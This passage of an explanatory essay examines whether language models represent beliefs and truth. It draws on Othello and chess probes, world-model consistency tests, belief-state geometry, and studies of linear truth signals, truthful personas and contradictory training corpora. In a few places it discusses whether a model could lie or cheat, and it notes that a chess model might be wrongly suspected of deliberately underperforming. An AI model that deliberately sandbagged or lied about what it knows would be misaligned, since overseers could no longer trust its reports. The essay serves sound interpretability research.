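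An earlier version of the result, with 99.2 per cent accuracy per square, drew the objection that the probe might get only half of the positions entirely right. With 64 squares, an error rate of 0.8 per cent means an average of 0.51 wrong squares per position. If no position had more than one error, 51 per cent of positions would contain a mistake. If the errors fell independently, 0.992⁶⁴ or about 60 per cent of positions would have none, and if they clustered in a few positions the share would be higher. At 99.6 per cent accuracy, at least 74 per cent of positions would be entirely right. So the probe is good evidence about what the model represents about a given square, but weaker evidence about anything that depends on many squares at once, such as whether a king is in check. Some of the errors may also come from the probe rather than the model.

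Karvonen tested whether the model uses its internal board by deleting from it a piece the model was about to move. The larger model's moves were then checked against a board without that piece. About 41 per cent were legal before the edit, because the model usually tried to move the missing piece, and 92 per cent were legal after it. The edit was imprecise, however, and in one example it also blurred the positions of the other pawns.

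Chess models also represent the skill of the players. A probe could tell games by weak players from games by strong ones with about 90 per cent accuracy, compared with 69 per cent on an untrained network. When games began with twenty random moves, the larger model scored 17 per cent against a weak setting of the chess program Stockfish. Adding a vector for high skill raised this to 43 per cent. Karvonen suggests that the model took the random opening for weak play and predicted more of it. The model had learned to continue games at the players' apparent skill level, so someone who knew only that it could play better might wrongly suspect it of holding back.

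### When good predictions hide a bad map

Legal moves are poor evidence that a model represents the board coherently. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows this with a thought experiment in which two players drop discs into seven columns, each 1,000 discs deep, until all are full. A model that picks a column at random has no information about the position, but its move is legal in more than 99 per cent of positions because the columns are rarely full.

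Vafa and colleagues therefore compare longer continuations. If two different series of moves lead to the same position, the same continuations are legal after both. They sample 30 continuations that the model accepts after the first series, meaning that it gives each move a probability above 1 per cent, and check whether it also accepts them after the second. The model fails on that pair if it rejects any of them. A companion test takes two different positions, finds continuations that are legal in only one of them, and measures how many of these the model accepts in that position and rejects in the other.

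They applied these tests to Li and colleagues' two Othello models and to transformers trained on directions for trips through Manhattan. The Manhattan models almost always chose a possible next turn, and probes identified the current intersection more than 90 per cent of the time. The last column of the table shows how many sequences remained valid to the end when the experimenters replaced one move in ten with another legal move at random.

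| Training data | Same position, same continuations | Different positions told apart | Valid with 10% detours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Othello, human games | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.05 |
| Othello, random games | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Manhattan, shortest routes | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Manhattan, random walks | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The Othello model behind the probing results passes, so its board is more than an artefact of the probe. The model trained on human games fails badly. Part of its score of zero might have a cause other than failing to track the board, since a model that predicts human players could use the order of the moves to infer who is playing and predict different moves from the same position. That can't explain its detour results, which count only illegal moves.

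It is less clear why models trained on human games do so much worse. Karvonen points out that there were far fewer human games, and a chess model can learn to track the board from human games when it has millions of them. But quantity doesn't seem to be the only factor. A third Manhattan model was trained on ten times as many journeys as the shortest-route model, all along slightly altered shortest routes, and scored 0.05 on the first test. Random games include positions that purposeful players avoid, and a model may have to track the whole board to predict which moves are legal there.

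The random-walk model is the most difficult case for anyone who relies on probes. A probe could read the current location from the model 99 per cent of the time, yet the model's predictions about what could follow were inconsistent for half of the positions. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) repeats the warning that probes might wrongly suggest a sound world model. It also cites a 2024 analysis by jylin04 and colleagues, who found that the Othello model's world model was fragmented. By contrast, *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats the Othello model as a compelling example of an internal record of a changing world.

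### Can the model use the board for anything else?

A person who believes that E6 is black can use that belief to choose a move or to count the black discs. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether Othello models could use information about the board for new tasks. They assigned a random label, 0 or 1, to each position and fine-tuned the models on a small number of labelled games. A model that organises games by their positions should give the same label to two games that reach the same position, and should usually be able to give different labels to different positions.

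Training on Othello gave the transformer no advantage in the new task. On a scale where 1 is perfect, it scored 0.70 for treating identical positions alike, compared with 0.71 for an untrained transformer. It scored 0.62 for distinguishing different positions, compared with 0.84 for the untrained one. Four other kinds of network improved on the first measure, three of them substantially, but all got worse on the second.

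The models tended not to distinguish between positions that allow the same next moves. In a related test, Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned models to write out the board, and the incorrect boards often allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. The researchers conclude that the models recover "enough of" the board to work out which moves are legal. In the same study, a transformer predicted planetary orbits almost perfectly. But when the researchers fine-tuned it to predict gravitational forces, its predictions implied a different law for each sample of solar systems, none of which was Newton's.

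These results need not contradict the earlier ones, because the two experiments measure different things. The interventions show that information about the squares controls which moves a finished model predicts as legal. The 2025 test measures what a model learns when fine-tuning changes its weights. How well these models played is also somewhat uncertain, since Vafa and colleagues give the share of legal top predictions as about 90 per cent in one passage and nearly 100 in another. The safest reading is that the Othello model does represent the board, but in a way tied to finding legal moves. The biography models were limited in a similar way, as they could state a birth month but not say directly whether it was even.

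### When the correct belief is a probability

The rules of Othello leave no doubt about the board, so a perfect observer is always certain. Most observers are not so lucky. In a hidden Markov process, a system moves among hidden states and emits a token at each step, and an observer who sees only the tokens may be unable to tell which state the system is in. The best they can do is to assign each state a probability. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, call this set of probabilities a belief state, and updated it with each new token x by the rule

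η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

where η lists the current probabilities and each entry of the matrix T⁽ˣ⁾ is the chance of emitting x while moving from one particular state to another. The denominator makes the new probabilities add up to 1.

One of their examples repeats a cycle of three steps: a 0, a 1, then a random bit. An observer who arrives partway through and sees 0 followed by 1 knows that the random bit comes next. An observer who sees 1 followed by 0 can't tell whether the fixed 0 or the fixed 1 comes next, and should consider them equally likely. Both observers therefore give 0 and 1 equal chances of being the next token. But the first knows that the token after that will be 0, while the second should expect a 1 there three times out of four. Their beliefs differ even though they make the same prediction for the next token.

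Shai and colleagues trained transformers on processes of this kind and used linear regression to look for the correct probabilities in the activations. In a process with three hidden states, the correct belief states form an intricate fractal when plotted. The regression recovered this pattern, even when fitted on a fifth of the data and tested on the rest. The pattern vanished when they shuffled which belief went with which input. In a second process, many different beliefs lead to the same next-token prediction. Distances between the model's internal states closely matched distances between the correct beliefs (R² of 0.95), but matched distances between next-token predictions much less well (0.31). Here the regression needed activations from all the layers, because the last layer alone did not keep these beliefs apart. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer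 representations* (2025) reports that the same geometry appears in recurrent networks, an older architecture.

A regression shows only that the information is present, so it is weaker evidence than the Othello interventions that the model uses the information. It is still relevant to what a test of belief should look for. If a model is evenly split between Porto and Lyon because its corpus is, answering "Lyon" does not contradict a belief in Porto. A probe that has to name one town would hide the split.

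### A move is not an assertion

Games are useful for studying belief because the true state of the board is known exactly after every move, and researchers can change the model's internal representation of it. *MetaOthello* (2026) goes further by varying the rules, so that the same moves produce different boards. The model trained on random Othello games meets the standards of consistency, internal state and use, so it can fairly be said to believe that E6 is black, at least for the purpose of choosing a legal move.

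The model can't lie about E6, though, because it makes no statement about that square. In the notation of Ren and colleagues, the rules supply the truth (T) and the probe with the intervention supplies the belief (B), but there is no statement (S). An illegal move is an error, whether it comes from a wrong internal board, a correct one that the model did not use, or an unlucky random draw.

Cheating at a game may be close to lying, since a cheat passes off an illegal move as legal to an opponent who relies on the rules. The Othello model only continues a list of tokens, and its training gave it neither an opponent nor any notion of deceiving one, so it would not be cheating even if it knowingly made an illegal move. *Chess as a Testbed for Language Model State Tracking* uses a notation for moves that allows prompts to draw out parts of the position. These prompts and their completions are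 closer to questions and answers, but each answer is still the continuation of a game.

An experimenter could supply the missing S by adding sentences about the board to the corpus, such as "E6 is black", some from reliable reporters and some from reporters who always name the wrong colour. The intervention could then distinguish between different causes of the same false statement. Suppose the model says that E6 is black when it is white, and the experimenter changes the internal E6 from white to black. The model should still say black if its statement was a guess unconnected with the board, but it should switch to white if it was reversing what it held to be true.

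The same test would work for Renn if a probe could find his birthplace in the model's activations. A model that answers "Lyon" because it is avoiding Porto should stop saying "Lyon" once the experimenter changes the birthplace encoded in its activations to Lyon.

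## Why would a model trained only to predict text learn to separate true from false?

Researchers have found that many large language models separate true statements from false ones in their activations. A single linear probe can put "2 + 2 = 4" on one side of a boundary and "The capital city of France is Rome" on the other, and the same boundary works for statements on many other subjects. This is puzzling because the training loss doesn't depend on whether a statement is true.

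Tracking the board helped the Othello model predict moves, because the board determines which moves can come next. Tracking falsehoods would similarly help a language model if the truth of one sentence helped to predict the next. *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel et al., 2025) proposes the truth co-occurrence hypothesis, that true statements tend to appear near other true statements and false ones near other false ones. For example, the claim that the Earth is flat is more likely than usual to appear after the claim that the moon landing was a hoax. A model that represents the moon landing claim as false can therefore better predict the flat-Earth claim.

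### Two statements, one hidden draw

Ravfogel and colleagues designed a corpus in which the hypothesis holds by construction, so that they could study it in isolation. Every training sequence contains two subjects, each followed by an attribute, such as "France Paris Japan Tokyo". Before writing a sequence, the generator makes one hidden draw. With probability ρ, the truth rate, it gives both subjects their correct attributes. Otherwise it picks both attributes at random from the whole list, which might produce "France Lima Japan Oslo".

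The only clue in the sequence to the result of the draw is whether the first attribute is correct for its subject. This clue is almost perfectly reliable. If the list has 512 attributes, a random pick is correct only once in 512 times on average.

The value of the clue can be calculated. Let A be the number of attributes, and take a model that has memorised every correct attribute but ignores the opening pair. After "Japan", its best prediction gives Tokyo a probability of p and every other attribute a probability of q:

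p = ρ + (1 − ρ)/A  and  q = (1 − ρ)/A

Its average loss, in bits, is the entropy of this prediction:

L₀ = −p log₂ p − (A − 1) q log₂ q

A model that also infers the draw has no loss on true sequences, because it predicts Tokyo with certainty. On false sequences it can do no better than spread its probability evenly over the list, at a cost of log₂ A. Its average loss is

L₁ = (1 − ρ) log₂ A

As A grows, p approaches ρ and the total probability of the other attributes approaches 1 − ρ. The cost of each of those attributes, −log₂ q, equals log₂ A − log₂(1 − ρ). The terms with log₂ A therefore cancel when we subtract L₁ from L₀, and the saving tends to the binary entropy of ρ:

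L₀ − L₁ → H₂(ρ) = −ρ log₂ ρ − (1 − ρ) log₂(1 − ρ)

The two parts of this formula correspond to the savings on true and on false sequences.

| Truth rate ρ | Bits saved on a true sequence | Bits saved on a false sequence | Average saving in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 2.32 | 0.72 |
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 6.64 | 0.08 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 9.97 | 0.01 |

With 512 attributes, the exact savings for the first three rates are at most about 1 per cent smaller. The average saving is greatest when half of the sequences are true, because the draw is then hardest to guess. At ρ = 0.99, about four-fifths of the saving comes from the 1 per cent of sequences that are false. On these sequences, a model that ignores the opening pair confidently predicts Tokyo and incurs a large loss when another city follows.

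The model lowers its loss by being confident about what follows when the opening pair is true and unsure when it is false. It can't predict which falsehood will follow a false pair, because the attribute is random.

### How the model compares what it recalls with what it reads

The calculation shows that a truth signal would be useful. To explain how a network could compute one, Ravfogel and colleagues use a transformer simple enough to analyse by hand. It has one layer, and its attention is fixed so that each position averages all the tokens up to that point equally. Each token has its own separate coordinates in the activations, and training adjusts only one matrix, W, which determines what each token contributes to the average.

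After training, "France" contributes evidence for Paris and subtracts a marker for France. "Paris" does the reverse, adding the marker for France and subtracting evidence for Paris. If square brackets stand for separate coordinates and a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ are positive numbers, then

W(France) = −a₁[France] + b₁[evidence for Paris]

W(Paris) = a₂[France] − b₂[evidence for Paris]

When the two tokens appear together, these contributions largely cancel, and if a₁ = a₂ and b₁ = b₂ they cancel completely. "France Lima" leaves four terms, because "Lima" adds a marker for Peru and subtracts evidence for Lima, and "France" contributes nothing that cancels either one. The squared length of the sum is 2a₁a₂ + 2b₁b₂ larger for a mismatch than for a match.

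A linear probe can't detect this difference before normalisation, because the activations are still a sum of one part that depends only on the subject and another that depends only on the attribute. Exchanging the capitals in the true pairs "France Paris" and "Peru Lima" gives the false pairs "France Lima" and "Peru Paris". The two true pairs contain the same four tokens as the two false pairs, so both sets have the same total score on any linear probe. No boundary can therefore put both true pairs on one side and both false pairs on the other.

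Transformers routinely rescale their activations in a step called layer normalisation, which in this model divides the vector by its length. The vector always includes one coordinate of size 1 for the current token and another for its position. Suppose that a₁, a₂, b₁ and b₂ all equal 1 and that the other contributions of the positions cancel. When the model reads the opening attribute, the vector has a length of √2 for a match and √3 for a mismatch. After division, the position coordinate is 0.71 for a match and 0.58 for a mismatch, so a probe that uses only this coordinate can now separate true pairs from false ones.

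The same division changes the model's confidence. When the sequence reaches "Japan", the model adds evidence for Tokyo. After "France Paris", the evidence for Paris has cancelled, so Tokyo stands out, and dividing by the vector's short length keeps the evidence for Tokyo strong. After "France Lima", the evidence for Paris remains and equals the evidence for Tokyo, and dividing by a greater length weakens both. The model's prediction is then much flatter, though it still has small peaks at Paris and Tokyo that an ideal predictor would not have.

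In a run with twenty subjects and a truth rate of 0.8, the links from subjects to attributes formed first, then the subtractions, and finally the links from attributes back to subjects. Ravfogel and colleagues also prove, for a version without positions, that three large training steps are enough to produce this structure. The first two steps improve the prediction of the first attribute from its subject, and the last improves the prediction of the second attribute. Without normalisation, training would not produce most of the structure beyond the initial links.

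### Memory first, truth later

In the main experiment, Ravfogel and colleagues used a less restricted model and trained all of it, including the attention and the embeddings (the vectors that represent tokens). The data contained 512 subjects and 512 attributes, and 99 per cent of the sequences were true. At intervals, they trained probes to tell true sequences from false ones, using equal numbers of each so that a probe could not succeed by labelling every sequence true.

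The model memorised the attributes within the first 1,000 batches of 128 sequences. It then gave the correct attribute a probability close to 1 even when the opening pair was false. The truth signal appeared abruptly at around 7,500 batches, after nearly a million sequences, of which fewer than 10,000 would have been false. At about the same time, the model began giving the correct attribute a lower probability after a false opening pair.

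This order makes sense, because the model can't compare a recalled attribute with a written one until it can recall the attribute. A model can therefore memorise a whole corpus before it separates true statements from false ones. An experimenter who tested this model at 1,000 batches would find no truth signal, but would be wrong to conclude that the model didn't know the facts.

The trained model seems to work much like the simplified one. Its attention approximately averaged the opening subject and attribute. Along the main direction of variation, a subject's embedding was roughly the negative of its attribute's embedding, so matching pairs again cancelled. Probes did no better than chance before normalisation but succeeded after it.

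The result also held with two or three layers and for most sizes of model and corpus. The main exception was the narrowest model, whose activations had only 32 numbers. In four out of five runs with three layers, the model made the comparison at the first attribute and then copied the result to the second subject, where it was needed. The signal appeared later at higher truth rates, but it still appeared at 0.999, where inferring the draw saves only about a hundredth of a bit. Ravfogel and colleagues have no theory that predicts the length of the delay.

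They then moved from four-token sequences to English sentences from CounterFact, a collection of simple factual statements, for instance about the languages people speak or where they work. For each true statement, they made a false one by substituting another attribute of the same kind. They joined statements in pairs, both true or both false, again with a truth rate of 0.99, and trained small transformers on one kind of fact at a time. Unlike the earlier models, these had two attention heads per layer and the additional processing layers of an ordinary transformer.

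These models also memorised the facts first and developed a truth signal later. By the end of training, a linear probe could separate true from false almost perfectly in the last layer, and the models had become less confident in the memorised attribute after a false statement. Memorisation took about equally long in all the runs, but the speed at which this confidence fell varied a good deal. The result shows that the effect doesn't depend on a bare-bones network or on sequences of four tokens. It is weaker evidence about ordinary prose, because the experimenters still imposed a perfect correlation between neighbouring statements. (The same study reports that false statements in the prompt make the pretrained model Llama 3 less confident of correct answers too.)

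### What happens when every sentence is true

At ρ = 1 the corpus contains no falsehoods, so the binary entropy is zero and inferring the draw does not reduce the loss. As this would suggest, the fully trained model developed no truth signal. But the simplified model, with its fixed attention, did develop one, even though it was trained only on true sequences. Its activations separated true sequences from false ones, and its predictions were less confident after a false opening.

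The difference comes from attention. The simplified model averages over "France", "Paris" and "Japan" when it predicts "Tokyo". Any leftover trace of "France" or "Paris" lengthens the vector, and normalisation then weakens the evidence for "Tokyo". Training therefore favours weights that make "France" and "Paris" cancel. A false pair doesn't cancel, so it produces a longer vector than a true pair, even though training never rewarded the model for distinguishing the two.

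A model that can adjust its attention can solve the task more easily by attending only to "Japan". Ravfogel and colleagues show that training pushes attention toward this solution when every sequence is true. If the model attends only to "Japan", the opening pair has no effect at the position where the model predicts the last token, so a probe there can't detect whether the pair matched.

When some sequences are false, a model that ignores the opening pair predicts less well because it doesn't use the pair to infer the draw. This explains why continuing to attend to the pair would help, but not how training produces the solution. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis of attention leaves this open.

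As the simplified model shows, a researcher who finds a truth signal in a model can't conclude that falsehoods clustered in its training text, or even that the text contained any. The signal may be a side effect of how the model removes information it no longer needs.

### The rival account: recognising who is speaking

Besides the facts, ordinary text often contains clues to whether a statement is true, such as a familiar source or a style that suggests an encyclopedia or a conspiracy website. In *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023), Nitish Joshi and colleagues use such clues to explain how a model could learn to separate true from false. They call the sources of text agents, and suggest that truthful agents have enough in common to form a recognisable group, a truthful persona. A model that learns to recognise the group can predict that a member will be right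 about a new subject. The researchers hypothesise that models infer such a persona from the context and continue the text accordingly, and that models can do so only if the truthful agents in their training data share features.

For the first part, Joshi and colleagues used Alpaca, an instruction-following model. A probe that saw only Alpaca's activations for a question could predict whether its answer would be truthful, with an F1 score (which combines false alarms and misses) of about 65 per cent, somewhat above chance. They also fine-tuned Alpaca on truthful answers to questions about common misconceptions. Its rate of truthful answers to unrelated questions rose from 39 to 74 per cent according to an automatic judge, and from 32 to 58 per cent according to human judges. Fine-tuning on ordinary quiz questions did not help, so practice at answering questions can't explain the improvement.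 But nobody knew exactly what Alpaca had learned in pretraining, so these results could not show where its sensitivity to truth came from.

Joshi and colleagues therefore trained four-layer transformers from scratch on invented arithmetic. Each equation consists of a token naming an agent, two numbers joined by an invented operator, and the result. Every operator has two interpretations, and the experimenters label one of them true. If an operator's true interpretation is addition and its false one is subtraction, a truthful agent applying it to 3 and 2 gets 5, and an untruthful agent gets 1. No agent is perfectly consistent, but a truthful one uses the true interpretation at least 80 per cent of the time and an untruthful one at most 20 per cent.

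One experiment compared two corpora, each with four agents and between 8 and 20 operators. In one corpus, two agents were truthful about every operator and the other two about none, so the truthful agents formed a group. In the other, each agent was truthful about a different set of operators. The researchers trained a probe on half of the operators to predict, just before the model gave its result, whether the result would be true, and tested it on the other half. The probe did better on models trained on the corpus with a truthful group, whatever the number of operators, and its performance on them varied less.

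Another experiment tested whether a model extends an agent's reputation to a new subject. Four of the seven agents never used the last of four operators in training. When the other three agents split into a truthful group and an untruthful group, the model predicted true results on the fourth operator for the agent that had been truthful about the first three, and false results for the agent that had been untruthful. When they formed no such groups, the model predicted false results even for the most truthful agent. The model seems to have generalised from the agent most similar to it in training, which agreed with it on two operators but was wrong about the fourth.

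Joshi and colleagues also tested whether the model computed only the answer it was about to give. They trained probes on the last layer to read a digit of the true result and a digit of the false one, for agents the model had never seen use the operator. The probes read the true digit with 92 to 100 per cent accuracy and the false one with 79 to 96 per cent. Control probes for the results of unrelated operations reached only 45 to 48 and 24 to 25 per cent. The model apparently computes both results and then selects one depending on the agent. If so, its false answers don't come from ignorance of the true result, though that alone doesn't make them lies.

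### Where the accounts differ

Ravfogel and colleagues present their hypothesis as a simple way to make the persona account measurable. In both accounts, something hidden makes several statements true or false together, and a model predicts better if it infers what that is. But the model has different evidence in each case. The arithmetic corpus names the agent at the start of every equation, so the model can learn an agent's habits and predict a false result before any error has occurred. The four-token sequences have no named source and no differences in style, so the model can detect a falsehood only by comparing it with what it has memorised.

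The models also use the information differently. In the arithmetic corpus, falsehoods follow a rule, so the model can predict the false result that an untruthful agent will give. In the other corpus, falsehoods are random, so the model can only predict with less confidence. In this respect, the example of the moon landing and the flat Earth is closer to the arithmetic experiment than to the one it was meant to introduce, because one specific false statement leads to another specific one.

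The probes also measure different things, so a model could pass either test and fail the other. Joshi and colleagues' probe predicts whether the model is about to give a true answer, while Ravfogel and colleagues' probe detects whether a statement already in the text is true.

A controlled corpus could distinguish between the two explanations by making the clues conflict. Suppose a source that has always been reliable falsely says that Tobias Renn was born in Lyon. If the model relies only on the source, it should treat the sentence as true. If it compares the sentence with memory, it should register a mismatch, provided that it has stored Renn's birthplace. When a person's birthplace never appeared in the corpus, the model has no stored fact to compare and could only use what it has learned about the source. Pretrained models may well use both methods, and neither study rules that out.

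### Is it truth that the model separates?

Ravfogel and colleagues say that "truth" in their corpus means the attribute that occurs most often with a subject. At a truth rate of 0.99, the model sees "France Paris" in about 99 per cent of the sequences that begin with France. The mechanism detects agreement with the model's memory. If a generator wrote Lyon in 99 per cent of the sentences about Renn and Porto in the rest, the mechanism would mark Porto as false, even if Porto were correct on the experimenter's list.

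The random errors make the correct attribute unusually easy to identify because they are spread over 512 attributes. Even if only 1 per cent of sequences were true, Paris would still be the most frequent attribute after France. It would appear about 1.2 per cent of the time, roughly six times as often as any wrong attribute, each of which would appear about 0.19 per cent of the time.

Real errors tend to concentrate on a few plausible answers. People who get the capital of Australia wrong usually say Sydney. If 60 per cent of the statements in a corpus gave Sydney as the capital and 40 per cent gave Canberra, a model that relied on frequency would favour the false answer. Ravfogel and colleagues list uniform errors and the absence of logical relations between facts among their model's simplifications. In real text, some claims exclude or imply others, which gives a model further ways to detect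 contradictions.

The arithmetic corpus is even further from truth in the ordinary sense, because Joshi and colleagues chose at random which interpretation of each operator to call true. In the first experiment, two agents mostly use one set of interpretations and two mostly use the other. Swapping the labels "true" and "false" would produce the same kind of corpus. The model can learn that there are two groups, but nothing in the equations makes either group the truthful one. Joshi and colleagues caution that their evidence shows that models can group agents by shared features, which might be superficial. They also made both interpretations about equally hard to compute, whereas in real text the truth might be easier or harder to model than the falsehood.

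The four-token corpus also has only one relation between subjects and attributes, and each CounterFact model learned only one kind of fact. These experiments therefore don't show why a single boundary in large models separates true from false statements about arithmetic, geography and much else. The same mechanism could explain this if a match in any relation shortens the vector, because normalisation could then turn all matches into the same signal. But a network that stores a person's birthplace, employer and language must first identify which of these a sentence concerns. Ravfogel and colleagues left generalisation between relations for future work.

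### Do false statements really cluster?

In the experiments, false statements occur together because the generator puts them together. Ravfogel and colleagues tried to find out whether this also happens in natural text, using a corpus in which annotators had labelled the events mentioned in each document. Of the 71,274 mentions with a definite label, they counted 2.09 per cent as certainly false. If these were scattered independently, two mentions from the same document would both be false about 4.4 times in 10,000. The observed rate was about twice that, at 9 in 10,000. The share of false mentions also varied 23 per cent more between documents than expected by chance. Ravfogel and colleagues concluded that false assertions cluster within articles.

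However, the labels in *MAVEN-FACT* (Li, Peng and colleagues, 2024) record whether a document presents an event as certain, possible or certain not to have happened, not whether the document is true. Annotators judged by the text alone and assumed it was true. In one example, a driver braked but was unable to stop in time. The event "stop" is labelled as certain not to have happened, although the sentence about the driver may be true. If a document falsely reported a battle, the battle would be labelled as certain.

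The clustering therefore concerns events that texts report as not having happened. It could have causes unrelated to truthfulness, since an article about a cancelled tour or a failed attack will often mention several things that did not take place. The labelling rules may also add to it. When an event certainly did not happen, annotators were instructed to treat the events that the document describes as its preconditions as not having happened either, so one negative label could produce others in the same document.

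The documents are also unlikely to contain clusters of falsehoods. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *MAVEN*, took them from the introductions of English Wikipedia articles about events, nearly a third of them military conflicts, although Ravfogel and colleagues describe them as news articles. Wikipedia is a single source that aims at accuracy, and its introductions contain little of the contrast between reliable and unreliable authors that the hypothesis depends on.

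Even if the labels did measure falsehood, the clustering would be weak compared with that in the experiments. After one negative mention, the chance that another from the same document is also negative would be about 4 per cent instead of 2. By the earlier calculation, knowing the status of one statement would save a model about 0.0003 bits on the next. If every document were entirely true or entirely false, the saving would be about 0.15 bits, about five hundred times as much. Evidence from many statements could add up over a long document, but these figures give no reason to expect anything close to the perfect correlation in the synthetic corpus.

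The hypothesis may still be right about the web as a whole, where some sites publish many falsehoods and others few. A direct test would need a large sample of pages whose claims somebody had checked against the world, not just against the page. An experimenter with a controlled corpus could also gradually weaken the link between neighbouring statements, so that a false opening makes a false continuation only somewhat more likely, and find the point at which the truth signal no longer forms.

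## When the training data contradict themselves, does the model favour the truth?

In Ravfogel and colleagues' corpus, the correct attribute was also the most common one, so a model could find the truth by choosing the most frequent answer. Konstantin Krestnikov trained transformers from scratch on corpora where frequency doesn't help, because every mathematical problem appears once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. The first version of his preprint reported that models prefer the correct solution unless the errors follow a consistent rule. In the latest version, he measures the preference differently, finds it much weaker, and withdraws part of his explanation for it.

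### Random errors and a coherent false rule

The main corpus has 5,000 problems in arithmetic, factoring, equation solving and differentiation, each with a step-by-step solution. One problem is to simplify 3(2x + 5) − 4x. The correct solution multiplies out the bracket to get 6x + 15 − 4x and ends with 2x + 15.

In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contain random errors. The program that writes the corpus replaces one step with a plausible but incorrect one, so the solution might end with 2x + 11. Nothing in the problem indicates which error will appear. In another version, the wrong solutions apply the same coherent false rule to every problem of a given type. The rule might multiply only the first term in a bracket, so that a(b + c) becomes ab + c. The problem above then gives 6x + 5 − 4x, or 2x + 5. A model can learn this rule just as it learns the correct one, and can apply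 it to new problems.

Krestnikov expected models to favour the truth over random errors but not over a coherent rule, because of how well each kind of error can be compressed. A model's total loss on a text, in bits, is the length of the code one would need to store the text with the help of the model's predictions. The principle of minimum description length favours the explanation with the smallest sum

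L(M) + L(D | M)

where L(M) is the number of bits needed to describe the model M, and L(D | M) the number needed to encode the data D once the model is given. A rule adds to this sum only once, whether it is true or false. Random errors add to it with every problem. If each of the 5,000 problems has four equally likely errors, recording which one occurred takes 2 bits per problem, or 10,000 bits in total.

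As Krestnikov acknowledges, the argument describes an idealised learner. It doesn't imply that a trained network will prefer the answers that are easier to predict. A model minimises its average loss by matching the frequencies in its corpus, so if half the solutions there are correct, it should give the correct one a probability of one half, however hard the errors are to predict. Any preference for the truth therefore departs from the best possible prediction, and would have to come from the ways real networks fall short of it.

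### How a model can win every comparison without a preference

Krestnikov first measured the preference by pair accuracy, which is how often a model assigned a higher probability to the correct solution of a problem than to one wrong solution. By this measure, models clearly favoured correct solutions over random errors, but not over solutions that followed a coherent false rule.

But the comparison includes only one of the possible wrong answers. Suppose that half the corpus's answers to a problem are correct and the rest are split equally among four errors. A model that copies these frequencies gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and each wrong answer 0.125. The correct answer is more probable in every comparison, so pair accuracy is 100 per cent, even though the wrong answers together also have a probability of 0.5. If the errors follow a coherent rule, one wrong answer receives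 all of that 0.5, and a model that copies the frequencies scores about 50 per cent. The contrast between random and coherent errors could therefore appear even if every model only copied the frequencies in its corpus.

The latest version of the preprint instead relies on what can be called the family share. If c is the correct solution and f₁ to fₙ are all the wrong solutions that the program could have written for the problem, then

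family share = P(c) / [P(c) + P(f₁) + … + P(fₙ)]

In the example, this is 0.5 / (0.5 + 4 × 0.125), or 0.5. A model that copies frequencies gets this neutral value however many errors are possible. It gets the same value if it has memorised which error the corpus contains, because that error then receives the full 0.5. A higher score means that the model gives the correct solution more probability, relative to the wrong ones on the list, than its frequency in the corpus would justify.

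The table gives results for random errors, in per cent. The models in the last column learned from a second corpus, where each text contains one solution, equally likely to be right or wrong.

| Parameters | Pair accuracy, main corpus | Family share, main corpus | Family share, second corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 million | 72 | 18.6 | 50.2 |
| 12 million | 84 | 31.6 | 57.6 |
| 26 million | 89 | 44.1 | 59.0 |
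| 86 million | 87 | 59.0 | 59.4 |

At 86 million parameters, the family share on the main corpus is 59.0 per cent and pair accuracy is 87.4 per cent. Pair accuracy is thus about four times as far above 50 per cent as the family share. The smallest model in the last column comes close to the frequency-copying model in the example. Its family share is almost exactly neutral, but it favoured the correct solution in 76 per cent of its pairs.

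When the truth competed with a coherent false rule, the family share at 86 million parameters was 48.8 per cent on the main corpus and 50.1 per cent on the second. The models gave the false system about as much probability as the true one.

Models favour a coherent false rule when it is more common than the truth. When 60 per cent of the solutions in the corpus used the false rule, a model with 3.5 million parameters preferred the false solution in 72 per cent of pairs. When 80 per cent used it, the model preferred the false solution in 90 per cent of pairs. Pair accuracy is a fair measure here because each problem has only one wrong answer. Correct solutions did better against random errors. When each problem had one correct solution and four different random errors, the neutral value fell to 20 per cent, but models with 86 million parameters had a family share of 36.1 per cent. They still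 gave most of the probability to wrong answers, but less than the 80 per cent share those answers had in the corpus.

### What the family share can miss

The smallest model's family share of 18.6 per cent may reflect weak mathematics rather than a strong preference for falsehood. Krestnikov checked this by training models on a corpus of multiplication problems without any wrong solutions, which should have produced a family share close to 100 per cent. The share was 99.7 per cent at 86 million parameters, but only 64.1 per cent at 3.5 million. A small model that hasn't mastered multiplication gives some probability to near misses, and many of these are on the list of wrong answers. The neutral value of 0.5 therefore applies only to models that can work out the correct answer. Below that level of skill, we can't infer a preference from a low score, which may even hide a small preference for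 the truth.

This leak lowers the score, so it can't explain why the largest model scored 59.0 per cent. But the score could also be too high, because the family share ignores any probability that a model gives to answers outside the list. Suppose that a model gives the correct answer its fair 0.5 but predicts the random errors only roughly. It might put 0.35 on errors that the program can make and 0.15 on errors that it can't. The family share is then 0.5 / 0.85, or about 59 per cent, even though the model has no preference for the truth. Errors that follow a coherent rule are easier to predict, so less of the probability would fall outside the list and the score would stay near 50 per cent.

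There is no evidence that this happened, but results from models trained without errors can't rule it out, because those models have no errors to predict. Krestnikov acknowledges that the family share is not the model's total probability for the correct answer, and that a score near 100 per cent from a model trained without errors doesn't exclude a bias in models trained on contradictions. He recommends that a repeat of his later experiments record the absolute probabilities, which would also show how much probability falls outside the list.

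### Right answers from a divided model

A model with no preference for the truth can still give mostly true answers. The frequency-copying model with four possible errors answers correctly half the time at temperature 1, and every time at temperature 0, where it always picks the most likely answer, which is the correct one.

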